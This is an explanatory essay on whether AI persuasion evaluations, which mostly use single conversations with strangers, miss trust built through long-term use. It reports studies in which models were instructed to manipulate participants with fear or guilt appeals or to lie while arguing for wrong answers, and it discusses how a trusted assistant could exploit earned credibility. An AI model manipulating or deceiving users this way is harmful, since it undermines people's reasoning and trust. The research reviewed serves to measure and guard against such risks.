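# Should evaluations of AI persuasion account for trust built through social embedding?

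## What persuasion evaluations measure and what social embedding means

A persuasion evaluation tests how much an AI system changes what people believe, intend or do, compared with a control group. Universities, AI companies and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run these tests because a system that reliably changes minds could help a political campaign or a fraudster, or sway the people who oversee it. In almost all of these tests, the participant has never met the persuader.

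Suppose someone hears the argument that charging drivers to enter the city centre would make buses faster and the air cleaner. They might hear it from a chatbot they opened two minutes ago for a paid survey, or from the assistant they have used every day for a year, which drafts their letters and was right about their boiler. They might also hear it in the same words from a close friend over dinner. Most people would expect the source to matter, though it is not obvious by how much, or even whether the assistant would be more persuasive than the unfamiliar chatbot. A test with the unfamiliar chatbot measures only how persuasive the argument is from that source.

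### How a persuasion experiment works

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used a design that is now typical. Participants recruited online rated their agreement with a UK policy stance on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned each participant to a text chat with a human or AI persuader, or to a control chat in which ChatGPT-4o discussed a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive chats lasted a median of 14 minutes. Participants then rated the same stance again.

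Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in traits such as age, politics and stubbornness, so later differences between the groups are not due to who was in them. The control chat accounts for changes unrelated to the argument, since people's answers drift when they face the same question twice. The first rating lets analysts compare people who gave the same initial rating, which makes the estimate more precise.

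A hypothetical study has 2,000 people, half in each group, whose ratings of the congestion charge start at an average of 40 out of 100. After the chats, the persuaded group averages 52 and the control group 42. The control group rose two points without hearing any argument, so the effect is the difference between the groups, 52 − 42 = 10 percentage points (pp). If individual answers have a standard deviation (SD, the usual measure of spread) of 25 points, the effect is 10 ÷ 25 = 0.40 SD, and the 95% margin of error on the 10 points is about ±2.2 points. If the first rating correlates at 0.8 with the second, adjusting for it reduces the margin to about ±1.3 points.

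Suppose another thousand people hear the same argument from an assistant they know well and end at 55, an effect of 13 pp. The relational effect is the difference in persuasive effect between a familiar or trusted source and a stranger who delivers the same message. Here it is 3 pp, or 0.12 SD. A one-shot evaluation, in which the participant meets the persuader once and as a stranger, has no such group, so it cannot measure this difference. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this gap, noting that their AI beat human strangers but might not beat people the audience already knows and trusts.

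The same persuasive effect can look small or large depending on the unit used to report it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the effect of one openly persuasive chat about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, in several units. The chat moved participants by 0.36 standard deviations (SD) on a three-question index, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. On a single proposal to pay $1,500 a month, it moved 21 percentage points (pp) of participants to the side the chatbot had argued for. A percentage point on a yes-or-no question like this means one more person in every hundred on that side, whereas on a 0–100 scale it means an average movement of one point along the scale. Standard deviations make different scales comparable, but they depend on how much opinions vary within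 the sample. A 10-point shift is 0.40 SD if the standard deviation is 25 points and 0.50 SD if it is 20.

Researchers also have to choose what to measure. Some have asked raters how persuasive a message seems. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) rejects this method because such ratings rarely track real changes of mind. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) separates persuasion, a shift in attitude, from reliance, following the AI's advice in a decision. In that study, changing the assistant's manner altered persuasion but had no detectable effect on reliance. A relationship with an AI could likewise affect what people do without changing what they say they think, or the reverse.

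### The parts of social embedding

Social embedding is a persuader's place in someone's continuing relationships and groups. It includes repeated contact, shared history and common acquaintances, which can occur separately. The friend at dinner has all of these, and the assistant someone has used for a year has some.

A track record is what a person has learned from how a source's earlier advice turned out. It affects source credibility, which is how expert and trustworthy the audience thinks the source is. A track record can be built in a single session. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) did this by having an AI assistant advise participants on four reasoning questions. The assistant was right on all, half or none of them, and a fifth question then tested how far participants would still follow its advice.

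Closeness is a feeling of warmth and of being known. A person can feel close to a source that is often wrong, or to one that does not feel close to them. A one-sided sense of friendship with a media figure or an AI character is called a parasocial relationship.

Similarity is likeness in background, outlook or taste. People tend to form ties with others who resemble them, which sociologists call homophily. A chatbot can imitate similarity in its first message, before it has any history with the user.

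A personal tie runs both ways. In *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a tie's strength as a combination of the time two people spend on it, its emotional intensity, how intimately they confide in each other, and the services they do for each other. He assumed for simplicity that ties are symmetric. An assistant fits this definition badly. A daily user gives it time and perhaps confides in it, but it doesn't confide in the user, and it provides most of the services.

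Position in a group is the part of social embedding least like anything in a chat conversation. It includes being an opinion leader, a person whose views others in the group seek out or follow, and having acquaintances in common. Granovetter argued that the stronger the tie between two people, the larger the share of their combined contacts whom they both know. If Ann is close to both Bill and Carol, then Bill and Carol will rarely be strangers. So when a close friend argues for the congestion charge, the listener may well hear the same argument from others in their circle, and those people may also hear about any disagreement.

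In ordinary life, these parts of social embedding tend to occur together. Granovetter cites evidence that people with stronger ties are more alike, and he argues that they also have more friends in common. So a study that finds friends more persuasive than strangers has not shown that closeness is the reason. To attribute the effect to one part, researchers have to vary it while holding the others constant, which is easier with an AI than with a friend.

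### Trust, familiarity and personalisation

Familiarity and confidence are often mistaken for trust. In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann (2000) warned against confusing trust with familiarity, which is a fact of living with something. Trust, for him, involves risk, because a person chooses to depend on someone when they could have declined, and would regret the choice if it turned out badly. He used "confidence" for cases in which people do not consider any alternative. On these definitions, a year of daily use makes an assistant familiar, but it shows trust only if the user acts on the assistant's advice when a mistake would hurt them. A user who asks it everything out of habit may only have confidence in it. A survey question about how much people trust a chatbot can pick up familiarity, confidence or trust.

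Personalisation means tailoring a message to data about its recipient, which even a stranger can do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave models their participants' initial attitudes and, in some versions, demographic details. This increased persuasion by only about 0.4 percentage points, but the result does not show what a long acquaintance would add. Commercial assistants blur the distinction between personalisation and acquaintance because they store what users tell them. After a year, an assistant is familiar to its user, has a track record and holds data about them.

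Some experiments have begun to study these separately. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a language model about their relationships on five consecutive days. One group's model was given no information about them, another's had summaries of earlier sessions, and another's had the results of a long intake survey. Perceived closeness and competence rose from session to session in every group, and personalisation made no detectable difference to either. Participants were randomly assigned to groups, but everyone had all five sessions, so some of the rise could reflect the changing daily topics or practice with the questionnaire.

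Yazan and colleagues varied personalisation and warmth within a single session. Their 407 participants read about a fictional flood barrier and a budget that experts recommended, then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. The assistant always used the same arguments, but presented them either neutrally or with greetings, praise and emojis, and either plainly or through analogies with the participant's own work and hobbies. The neutral, plain version was the most persuasive. People who trusted the assistant more were more persuaded, but trust did not explain the effects of warmth or tailoring. Participants rated their trust after the conversation, so being persuaded may have raised their trust rather than the reverse. Even so, the result suggests that adding a friendly tone and a few personal details to a chatbot is not an adequate test of trust.

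### From one conversation to a population

A large effect in an experiment can be a small one in a country. The two connect through simple accounting:

*population effect = (reach × effect on those reached × share that lasts) + spillover*

Reach is the share of people who receive the message. Chen and colleagues build their framework on the political scientist John Zaller's point that a voter has to receive a message before accepting it. Spillover is any effect on people who did not receive the message but know someone who did.

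If 5% of a population has the congestion-charge conversation and it moves them by 10 percentage points (pp), the population immediately moves by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 pp, excluding any spillover. This is the intent-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to a treatment whether or not a person receives it, provided that assignment doesn't affect people who never have the conversation. If 40% of the movement remains a month later, the population effect is then 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.2 pp, again excluding spillover.

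| Term | What a one-shot evaluation supplies | How social embedding could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Nothing: researchers pay people to have the conversation | Daily use gives an assistant more openings, and a friend needs no advertisement |
| Effect on those reached | An estimate for a stranger | The relational effect enters here and may be positive or negative |
| Share that lasts | An estimate, if researchers survey participants again | Later conversations could renew the effect or undo it |
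| Spillover | Nothing: participants take part separately | Friends can repeat the message to each other |

The share of a persuasive effect that lasts varies with how long researchers wait before measuring it again. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of the effect remained after one month in their 2025 experiments, and that 14% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months in their 2026 work. The share also varies with the outcome measured. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a chatbot's effect on an index of immigration attitudes kept 57% of its size over five weeks, but the increase in the percentage of people supporting one of the policies fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5, so less than 40% of that increase remained.

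Because the terms multiply, a relational effect can be real and still matter less than reach. In the example, raising the effect on people reached from 10 to 13 percentage points increases the total from 0.2 to 0.26 percentage points, while raising reach from 5% to 20% instead increases it to 0.8.

### Why one-shot tests could err in either direction

Jones and colleagues set out two opposite expectations, one of which is that people come to trust an assistant as they use it, because it proves accurate or because they grow attached to it. If so, tests on people new to the assistant understate its influence. Chen and colleagues think it very likely that chatbots will become more persuasive in this way, though they add that sustaining such long use would be costly. Velez and colleagues also point to repetition, since a real assistant can return to a subject for weeks. Trust in the assistant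 they built rose modestly over its first four weeks of paid use, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

But experience can also teach people to discount a source. Someone who has seen a chatbot invent a train time may be more skeptical of what it says about politics, while a participant who meets it once in an experiment has no chance to catch its errors and may give it the benefit of the doubt. This argument depends on people discovering the errors. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to rely less on a bad adviser only when they were shown the correct answers. People find out the same day that a train time was wrong, but it may take years to establish whether a congestion charge speeds up the buses. An assistant could therefore earn trust on questions people can check quickly, and that trust could make it more persuasive on questions they can't.

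Evaluations may also overstate persuasion for a reason unrelated to trust. After eight weeks of observing people use an assistant that tried to steer them, Velez and colleagues concluded that persuasive conversations may be rare when people aren't paid to have them. This is a claim about reach, so it is compatible with a large relational effect. The disagreement about trust concerns only the effect on people who are reached, and it includes whether a relationship with the assistant increases or reduces that effect. If an unfamiliar chatbot had a persuasive effect of 10 percentage points, the effect of an assistant used daily for a year might be 13 points or 7.

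## Today's evaluations: one conversation with a stranger

The largest evaluations of AI persuasion compare chatbots with alternatives as different as debating champions, campaign videos and cards with printed arguments. The format is almost always a single typed conversation with a stranger, usually lasting about ten minutes.

### AI against expert humans

Hackenburg and colleagues have probably made the most demanding comparison of AI with human persuaders. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of them, AI models and humans argued for positions on ten UK policy questions. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to an AI or a human.

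The human persuaders ranged from beginners to champions. The researchers recruited 132 ordinary people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They also selected 87 of the best performers from a four-round tournament among 1,154 Prolific users. All 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy questions themselves and did about eight hours of paid research on them. The 19 canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations of this kind. Everyone except the ordinary recruits competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

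| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific users | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to it, read its instructions, and look up what it would have written at any point in their own old conversations. Afterwards they made about half as many factual claims again, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. (The last row of the table compares the debaters with the AI in their own experiment. On that footing they had trailed by 6.0 points before coaching, rather than the 4.6 that comes from pooling three experiments.)

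When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, even the best, a coached debater, came out 4 points below the AI.

### What moved people who had no reason to trust the speaker

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how fast it writes. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI wait about as long as a debater would and write messages of about the same length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

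The handicap cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims persuaded more, and after adjusting for the number of claims, there was no detectable difference between human and AI persuaders. This doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, since the handicap changed speed and length together, but the participants' ratings fit that explanation. The handicap lowered the AI's ratings by about 12 points for how strong its arguments seemed and how much people felt they had learned, but by only 6 or 7 points for how much they enjoyed the chat and how well understood they felt.

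A more personal approach did not help the humans either. In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, although six exchanges of typed messages leave little time to build rapport.

The earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues, supported the same conclusion. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could shifted people's views by 8.3 percentage points on average, and an instruction to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness,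 while the researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power in initial training would add 1.6 points.

Personalisation was the weakest of the factors they tested. Its average benefit of about 0.4 points covers three methods, none of which gained more than one point. The most elaborate used a second model, trained on people's attitudes, their explanations of those attitudes and nine facts about their background and politics, to pick the reply most likely to persuade each person. An instruction to use deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judging and swaps personal experiences, did worse than the bare instruction to persuade. The researchers warn that this may be a weakness of AI rather than of the technique, for instance because people find AI less empathetic.

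These results describe what persuades people who have no history with the speaker, and may not hold for people who do. A person who trusts the source might need fewer facts, or might give each fact more weight. Optimising a model for persuasion raises a similar problem. In the same experiments, the researchers trained a model to predict how far each possible reply would shift someone's opinion within the conversation, then had the chatbot send the reply with the highest score. This made the open models they tested 2.3 points more persuasive. But if admitting an argument's weak points made a chatbot one point less persuasive today and three points more persuasive next month, because the listener came to see it as honest, a procedure that scores replies by their effect at the end of the chat would select against those admissions.

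A familiar source can damage its reputation if its errors come to light, but a stranger who argues once has little to lose by being wrong. When the later of the two GPT-4o versions was told to use information, fact-checking rated only 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims a persuader made was almost unrelated to whether participants thought it had lied or made things up.

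### From opinions to money

People give nothing up when they report a new opinion on a sliding scale, so Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations in their fourth experiment. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

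These effects had mostly faded when the researchers recontacted all the participants in September 2026. Among the 2,782 people from the first three experiments who rated their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave. These figures measure how the effect of one conversation fades when the persuader never returns to the subject, and the researchers say future work should test repeated conversations.

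In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested effects on people's actions as well as their opinions, and looked beyond politics. Their nine studies at Google DeepMind involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The researchers define manipulation as influence that gets around a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

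Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the study, the topic was a public policy, how best to divide an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or a choice between two invented food supplements. Some participants then discussed the topic for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to push them in one direction. Under one version of the instructions, the model was to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. Under the other, it had the same goal but was not to deceive anyone. A control group turned over cards that favoured one side. Afterwards participants gave their opinion again. They could also sign a petition or ask to speak to an adviser, and use some of their bonus to back their view.

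The control group's cards were one-sided too, so the study measures what a conversation adds to reading slanted material, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues measured what it adds to no persuasion at all. Akbulut and colleagues report their effects as odds ratios. If 20% of people who read the cards reversed their opinion and 30% of those who talked to the AI did, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.43, and the ratio about 1.7. Converting such a ratio into percentage points requires knowing what share of the people who read the cards reversed their opinion.

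The AI did best on investments, where it beat the cards at strengthening opinions, reversing them and getting people to stake their bonus. On public policy, it shifted opinions and got more signatures, but no more donations. On health, it had no detectable effect on what people did, and without the manipulative instructions it was less likely than the cards to strengthen an opinion. The manipulative techniques seem to have contributed little. In the policy studies, they appeared in 30.3% of responses when the AI was told to use them and in 8.8% when it wasn't, yet the two versions changed opinions about equally often.

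The cards worked unusually well in the health study, which is part of the reason the AI looked weak by comparison. The health cards presented their arguments as reviews by members of a focus group, while the policy cards used summaries of opinions found through a web search and the investment cards used the views of analysts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the focus group reviews may have appealed to people more. This is weak evidence, because the subjects and arguments differed as well, but it bears on social embedding because it would mean that people responded to hearing from others like themselves even when those others were fictitious.

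Results also varied by country. People in India differed from people in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a test in one country or on one subject cannot replace tests in other countries or on other subjects. The relationship between the AI and the person probably matters too, and the researchers list companionship and romance among the settings that still need study.

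### Ranking the models

Someone choosing between models, or deciding whether a new one needs extra safeguards, may care more about which model is more persuasive than about the size of the effect. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 people. The chatbots argued about whether to raise the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, and whether immigrants in the country illegally should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay.

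In the first experiment, in August 2025, the chatbots increased support for the lower fees by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. (These figures are the percentages of people who changed sides, not movements along a 0–100 scale.) The human in the video was also a stranger, and could not respond to viewers, which makes it hard to tell how much of the chatbots' lead came from the AI and how much from having a conversation. In the experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2025, a conversation with an AI was 41–52% more persuasive than a fixed message written by the same AI.

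The second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models and had them argue against whatever the participant already believed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people on average, OpenAI's GPT-5 moved 15.6%, Google's Gemini 3 moved 14.7% and xAI's Grok 4 moved 11.8%. The models ranked in the same order on both issues.

The ranking was less stable when the instructions changed. Claude's effect was 20.3 points and GPT-5's was 11.0 when the models were told to rely on information, but GPT-5 overtook Claude, 20.4 to 17.4, when they were told simply to persuade. This also conflicts with the earlier finding that supplying information is the best general strategy. Chen and colleagues think the difference probably comes from the models tested or from how the experiments varied the use of facts. Either way, a model's rank depends on both the model and its instructions.

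### What developers and regulators test for

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the severe risks for which the company assesses its most advanced models. The company sets a "critical capability level", a point at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. A model reaches that level for manipulation if it can substantially and systematically change what people believe and do in high-stakes settings "over the course of interactions with the model", and large-scale harm could reasonably result. The company calls the manipulation level exploratory and expects to revise it.

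The definition uses the plural "interactions", so it could cover a long relationship, but it doesn't require anyone to test one. It doesn't specify the number of interactions, the time between them, or whether the people involved should already know or rely on the model. Google DeepMind concluded in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that the model had not reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro was better at manipulation than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly better than earlier models. Google DeepMind reached this conclusion using the methods Akbulut and colleagues describe, in which participants talk to the model in a single session.

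The timing of such assessments makes relationships easy to miss. Google DeepMind assesses a new model before its first release outside the company, when no member of the public has used it. But people form habits and attachments with an assistant, and the company that runs the assistant can replace the underlying model while the name, the stored memories and the user's trust remain. A new model could therefore have millions of long-standing users on the day of its release.

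A deepening relationship with users would not trigger a new assessment either. The company reassesses later versions of a model when they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, and the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. But an assistant could gain influence because its users had come to depend on it, without any change in capability. Evidence of this would have to come from monitoring after release, which the framework does provide for.

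Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, like Google, refer to manipulation or something close to it in public documents about their models, though methods for measuring it remain limited. They add that the European Union's AI Act and its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI define harmful manipulation mainly by its results. The Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where these cause significant harm or are likely to. That kind of definition covers harm whether it took an afternoon or a year. But researchers cannot ethically cause significant harm to volunteers, so Akbulut and colleagues settled for small changes in opinion and small sums of money.

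### The humans were strangers too

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuades expert humans, but those experts were competitive debaters and charity canvassers, who specialize in persuading people they have never met. Apart from requiring them to type, the experiments tested them on something close to their usual work. The experiments did not test people whose influence depends on the participant knowing them, such as the participant's own doctor, sister or shop steward, so the result does not show whether an AI would beat a trusted friend. Hackenburg and colleagues point to evidence that text messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective.

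Their figures do show how much friendship would have to add for a friend to match the AI. An ordinary person moved strangers by 4.7 percentage points and the AI moved them by 12.9. In one conversation, an equally ordinary friend would need a relational effect of 8.2 points, nearly tripling what that person achieves with a stranger. A friend who was a champion debater would need 4.6. These would be large effects for a relationship to have, but a smaller one could be enough over a longer period. Months later the AI's lead over the human persuaders was only 1.5 points, and a friend who raised the subject a few more times in between might close that gap without being very persuasive on any single occasion.

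The AI may also have been at a disadvantage, though this was untested, because participants knew it no better than they knew the humans. In real life, many people would be comparing an assistant they use every day with friends they have had for years. Experiments in which both are strangers leave out any effect, good or bad, that familiarity would have on how persuasive each one is.

### What a test with strangers can settle

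Short trials leave out the relationships through which people usually form their opinions. This is a bigger problem for some uses of the trials than for others.

Comparisons between models are cleaner when every participant is a stranger to the model. If one group talked to an assistant they had chosen and used for a year, and another to a model they had never seen, the groups would differ in much more than the model. People who keep using an assistant probably already found it convincing. With strangers, random assignment avoids this problem, and another laboratory can repeat the test on new participants. Such tests are also quick. A new generation of models appeared just after Chen and colleagues launched their August experiment, and by early November they were testing that generation too. By the time a study requiring a year of daily use was finished, few people would still have been using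 the models it tested.

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited volunteers from the internet rather than a representative sample of the UK. They argue that the relative effects of different models and techniques probably carry over to the wider population even if the size of the effects does not, because earlier research found that experiments on such volunteers and on representative samples give closely related results. Applying this argument to AI systems that users already know requires the further assumption that familiarity adds roughly the same amount to every model's effect.

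In the minimum-wage results of Chen and colleagues for November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 16.7 points, GPT-5 by 14.5 and Grok 4 by 10.7. If long acquaintance added 3 points to each, the order would stay the same. If it added nothing to Claude and 3 points to GPT-5, GPT-5 would come first. Grok 4 would need to gain over 6 points more than Claude to overtake it. In general, two models keep their order as long as the effects of acquaintance differ by less than the gap between the models as strangers. A narrow gap is therefore more likely to be reversed than a wide one, particularly between models that differ in warmth, memory or reliability, any of which might change how a relationship develops.

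A critical capability level, however, concerns how much influence a model has, not just whether it has more than another. Suppose familiarity added 3 points to every model. A laboratory could test each new model on strangers, correctly find it no more persuasive than the last, and still underestimate how much all of them influence the people who use them most.

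## Trust learned from a track record

An assistant could gain influence over its regular users by being right. Suppose someone asks it why their boiler keeps losing pressure. It says a valve is faulty, and they replace the valve. They will probably give its next piece of advice more weight if the pressure then holds, and less if it drops again. If they move house before finding out whether the repair worked, following the advice won't have taught them how much to trust the assistant.

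The process has four steps: a person takes advice, finds out whether it was right, revises their opinion of the adviser, and weighs the next advice accordingly. (People might also trust an assistant because they have grown fond of it, but that requires no record of accuracy.)

How much a track record changes a person's trust depends on what they expected at the start, and an adviser who begins with a high reputation has little to gain from being right. For example, a person might expect an adviser to be right 80% of the time, and hold that view as firmly as if they had already seen it get 8 answers out of 10 right. Four more right answers would raise their estimate to 12 out of 14, or 86%, while four wrong ones would lower it to 8 out of 14, or 57%. The gain is 6 points and the loss is 23, even though the person gives every answer the same weight. If they had started at 5 out of 10, either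 run would have moved their estimate by 14 points.

### Credible and less credible people

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. Some students saw it attributed to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class considered trustworthy, and others to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% considered trustworthy. Across four topics, the articles shifted opinion towards their conclusions in a net 23.0% of cases when attributed to trusted sources, compared with 6.6% when attributed to distrusted ones. Students learned the facts about equally well either way, so the attribution seems to have affected their willingness to accept the conclusions rather than their learning.

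Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, with the effect of the trusted sources down to about 12% and that of the distrusted sources up to 14%. Hovland and Weiss suggested that people remember an argument but gradually stop connecting it with the person who made it, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. If the same happens with chatbots, a chatbot's bad reputation would limit its influence on the day of the conversation but have much less effect a month later.

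The experiment had no neutral source, so, as Hovland and Weiss pointed out, it could not show whether trust had added to the effect or distrust had reduced it. Without a neutral source, researchers cannot estimate a relational effect. Pornpitakpan (2004), in *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility*, reviewed five decades of such research and found that sources with high credibility generally persuade more than sources with low credibility, though under certain conditions credibility is a liability. These findings also come mainly from comparing high with low credibility. Oppenheimer already had a reputation before the experiment, so the students' response to his name does not show how people build trust from an adviser's results.

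### The weight of advice

Judge–adviser experiments come closer to this. A participant, the "judge", makes an estimate, hears an adviser's estimate, and may then revise their own. Researchers calculate the weight of advice:

*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)*

Someone might guess that the US Constitution was signed in 1760. The adviser says 1790, and the person changes their answer to 1769. They have moved 9 of the 30 years between their guess and the adviser's, so the weight is 9 ÷ 30 = 0.3. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it completely gives 1.

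According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, 0.3 is also the typical average in these experiments, so people favour their own judgement over the adviser's. The average can mislead, because a group also scores 0.3 if seven people out of ten ignore the advice and three adopt it outright. The formula also requires numerical advice, so it suits dates and prices better than opinions about a congestion charge.

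If a track record raised the weight from 0.3 to 0.5, the same advice would move the person guessing the date by 15 years instead of 9. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people quickly form a view of an adviser and that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes the low weight people give advice to a combination of little trust in it and confidence in their own first answer. A record could therefore matter most to people who would otherwise keep their own view.

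### Five conversations with a helpful or unhelpful AI

Jones and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with AI conversations. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe drops a rock overboard. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

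The researchers assigned the AI an answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, a helpful assistant argued for the right answer every time, a mixed one did so twice and an unhelpful one never did. Each assistant agreed with the participant's original answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two, so that people could not mistake agreement for accuracy. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always disagreed. In the versions with feedback, participants saw the correct answer after every conversation.

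The first three experiments used students and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The fourth recruited US adults online, used GPT-5, and included human advisers. The table gives the percentage of participants who adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| Experiment and adviser | Correct answers shown? | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, on a question the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95 | 80 | 61 |
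| 2: AI, on a question the participant was unsure about | No | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| 3: AI, against the participant's surest correct answer | Yes | 67 | – | 21 |
| 3: AI, against the participant's surest correct answer | No | 38 | – | 48 |
| 4: AI, on a question the participant felt sure about | Yes | 90 | 55 | – |
| 4: Human, on a question the participant felt sure about | Yes | 51 | 45 | – |

With feedback, the assistant's record made a large difference. In the third experiment, the helpful assistant talked 67% of people out of a correct answer they had been about 95% confident in, compared with 21% for the unhelpful one. Without feedback, there was no detectable difference in either experiment, and in the third the unhelpful assistant did slightly better. Because researchers randomly assigned both the record and the feedback in that experiment, the 46-point gap is good evidence that a visible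 record changes how far people follow an AI.

These percentages are much larger than the effects in political experiments, but the two are not comparable. The AI always disagreed with participants on the last question, which left the most room for them to change their answers, and few people hold strong opinions about canoes. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers.

A bad record did not always stop people from accepting an assistant's answers. In the first experiment, participants rated the unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% still took its answer on a question they were unsure about. They also thought its wrong answers were about equally likely to come from honest mistakes or from instructions to mislead, although the researchers had given it such instructions. Someone who mistakes a lie for an error may keep trusting an assistant that is working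 against them.

The third experiment also tested whether conversation builds a kind of trust that a track record alone does not. Some participants got only a one-line message stating the supposed correct answer. With feedback, 25% followed the message after a helpful record and 6% after an unhelpful one. Conversation persuaded far more people, but on the researchers' main measure, a helpful record made no more difference to conversations than to one-line messages. A secondary measure, the change in people's confidence, suggested that it made more difference to conversations, but this result was barely statistically significant. Participants may therefore have learned that the adviser's answers were worth following without coming to trust it as they would a person.

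### Why people without feedback did not learn

In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the AI disagreed with participants who received no feedback, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. They could often resist a false argument about a subject they felt sure of, but resisting it did not make them warier of the assistant next time. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. In terms of the four steps, they suspected that the advice was wrong but did not revise their view of its source.

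Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants had learned about advisers without being shown the right answers. Poor advisers were easier to recognize in their task than in one with two possible answers. An adviser who dates the US Constitution to 1450 is obviously poor, but one who picks the wrong answer out of two could easily have been unlucky. An AI can also give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer.

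Outside the laboratory, people may judge advisers by whether the advice matches their own opinion. This is sensible up to a point, since two people who are both usually right will usually agree. But it also favours advisers who just repeat what someone already thinks. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, let people choose between an accurate adviser and one who tended to agree with them. When participants dating historical events saw the correct answers, they chose the accurate adviser about 83% of the time. When they did not see the answers, their choices split almost evenly, with some people always choosing the accurate adviser and others always choosing the one who agreed with them. Jones and colleagues removed agreement as a signal by making the AI agree exactly half the time, so their results may not show what happens when an assistant habitually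 agrees with a user who gets no feedback.

### Human advisers gained less from being right

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. Across all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with the participant, people ended up with the AI's assigned answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. When the adviser disagreed in the first conversation, before either adviser had a track record, the figures were 83% and 50%.

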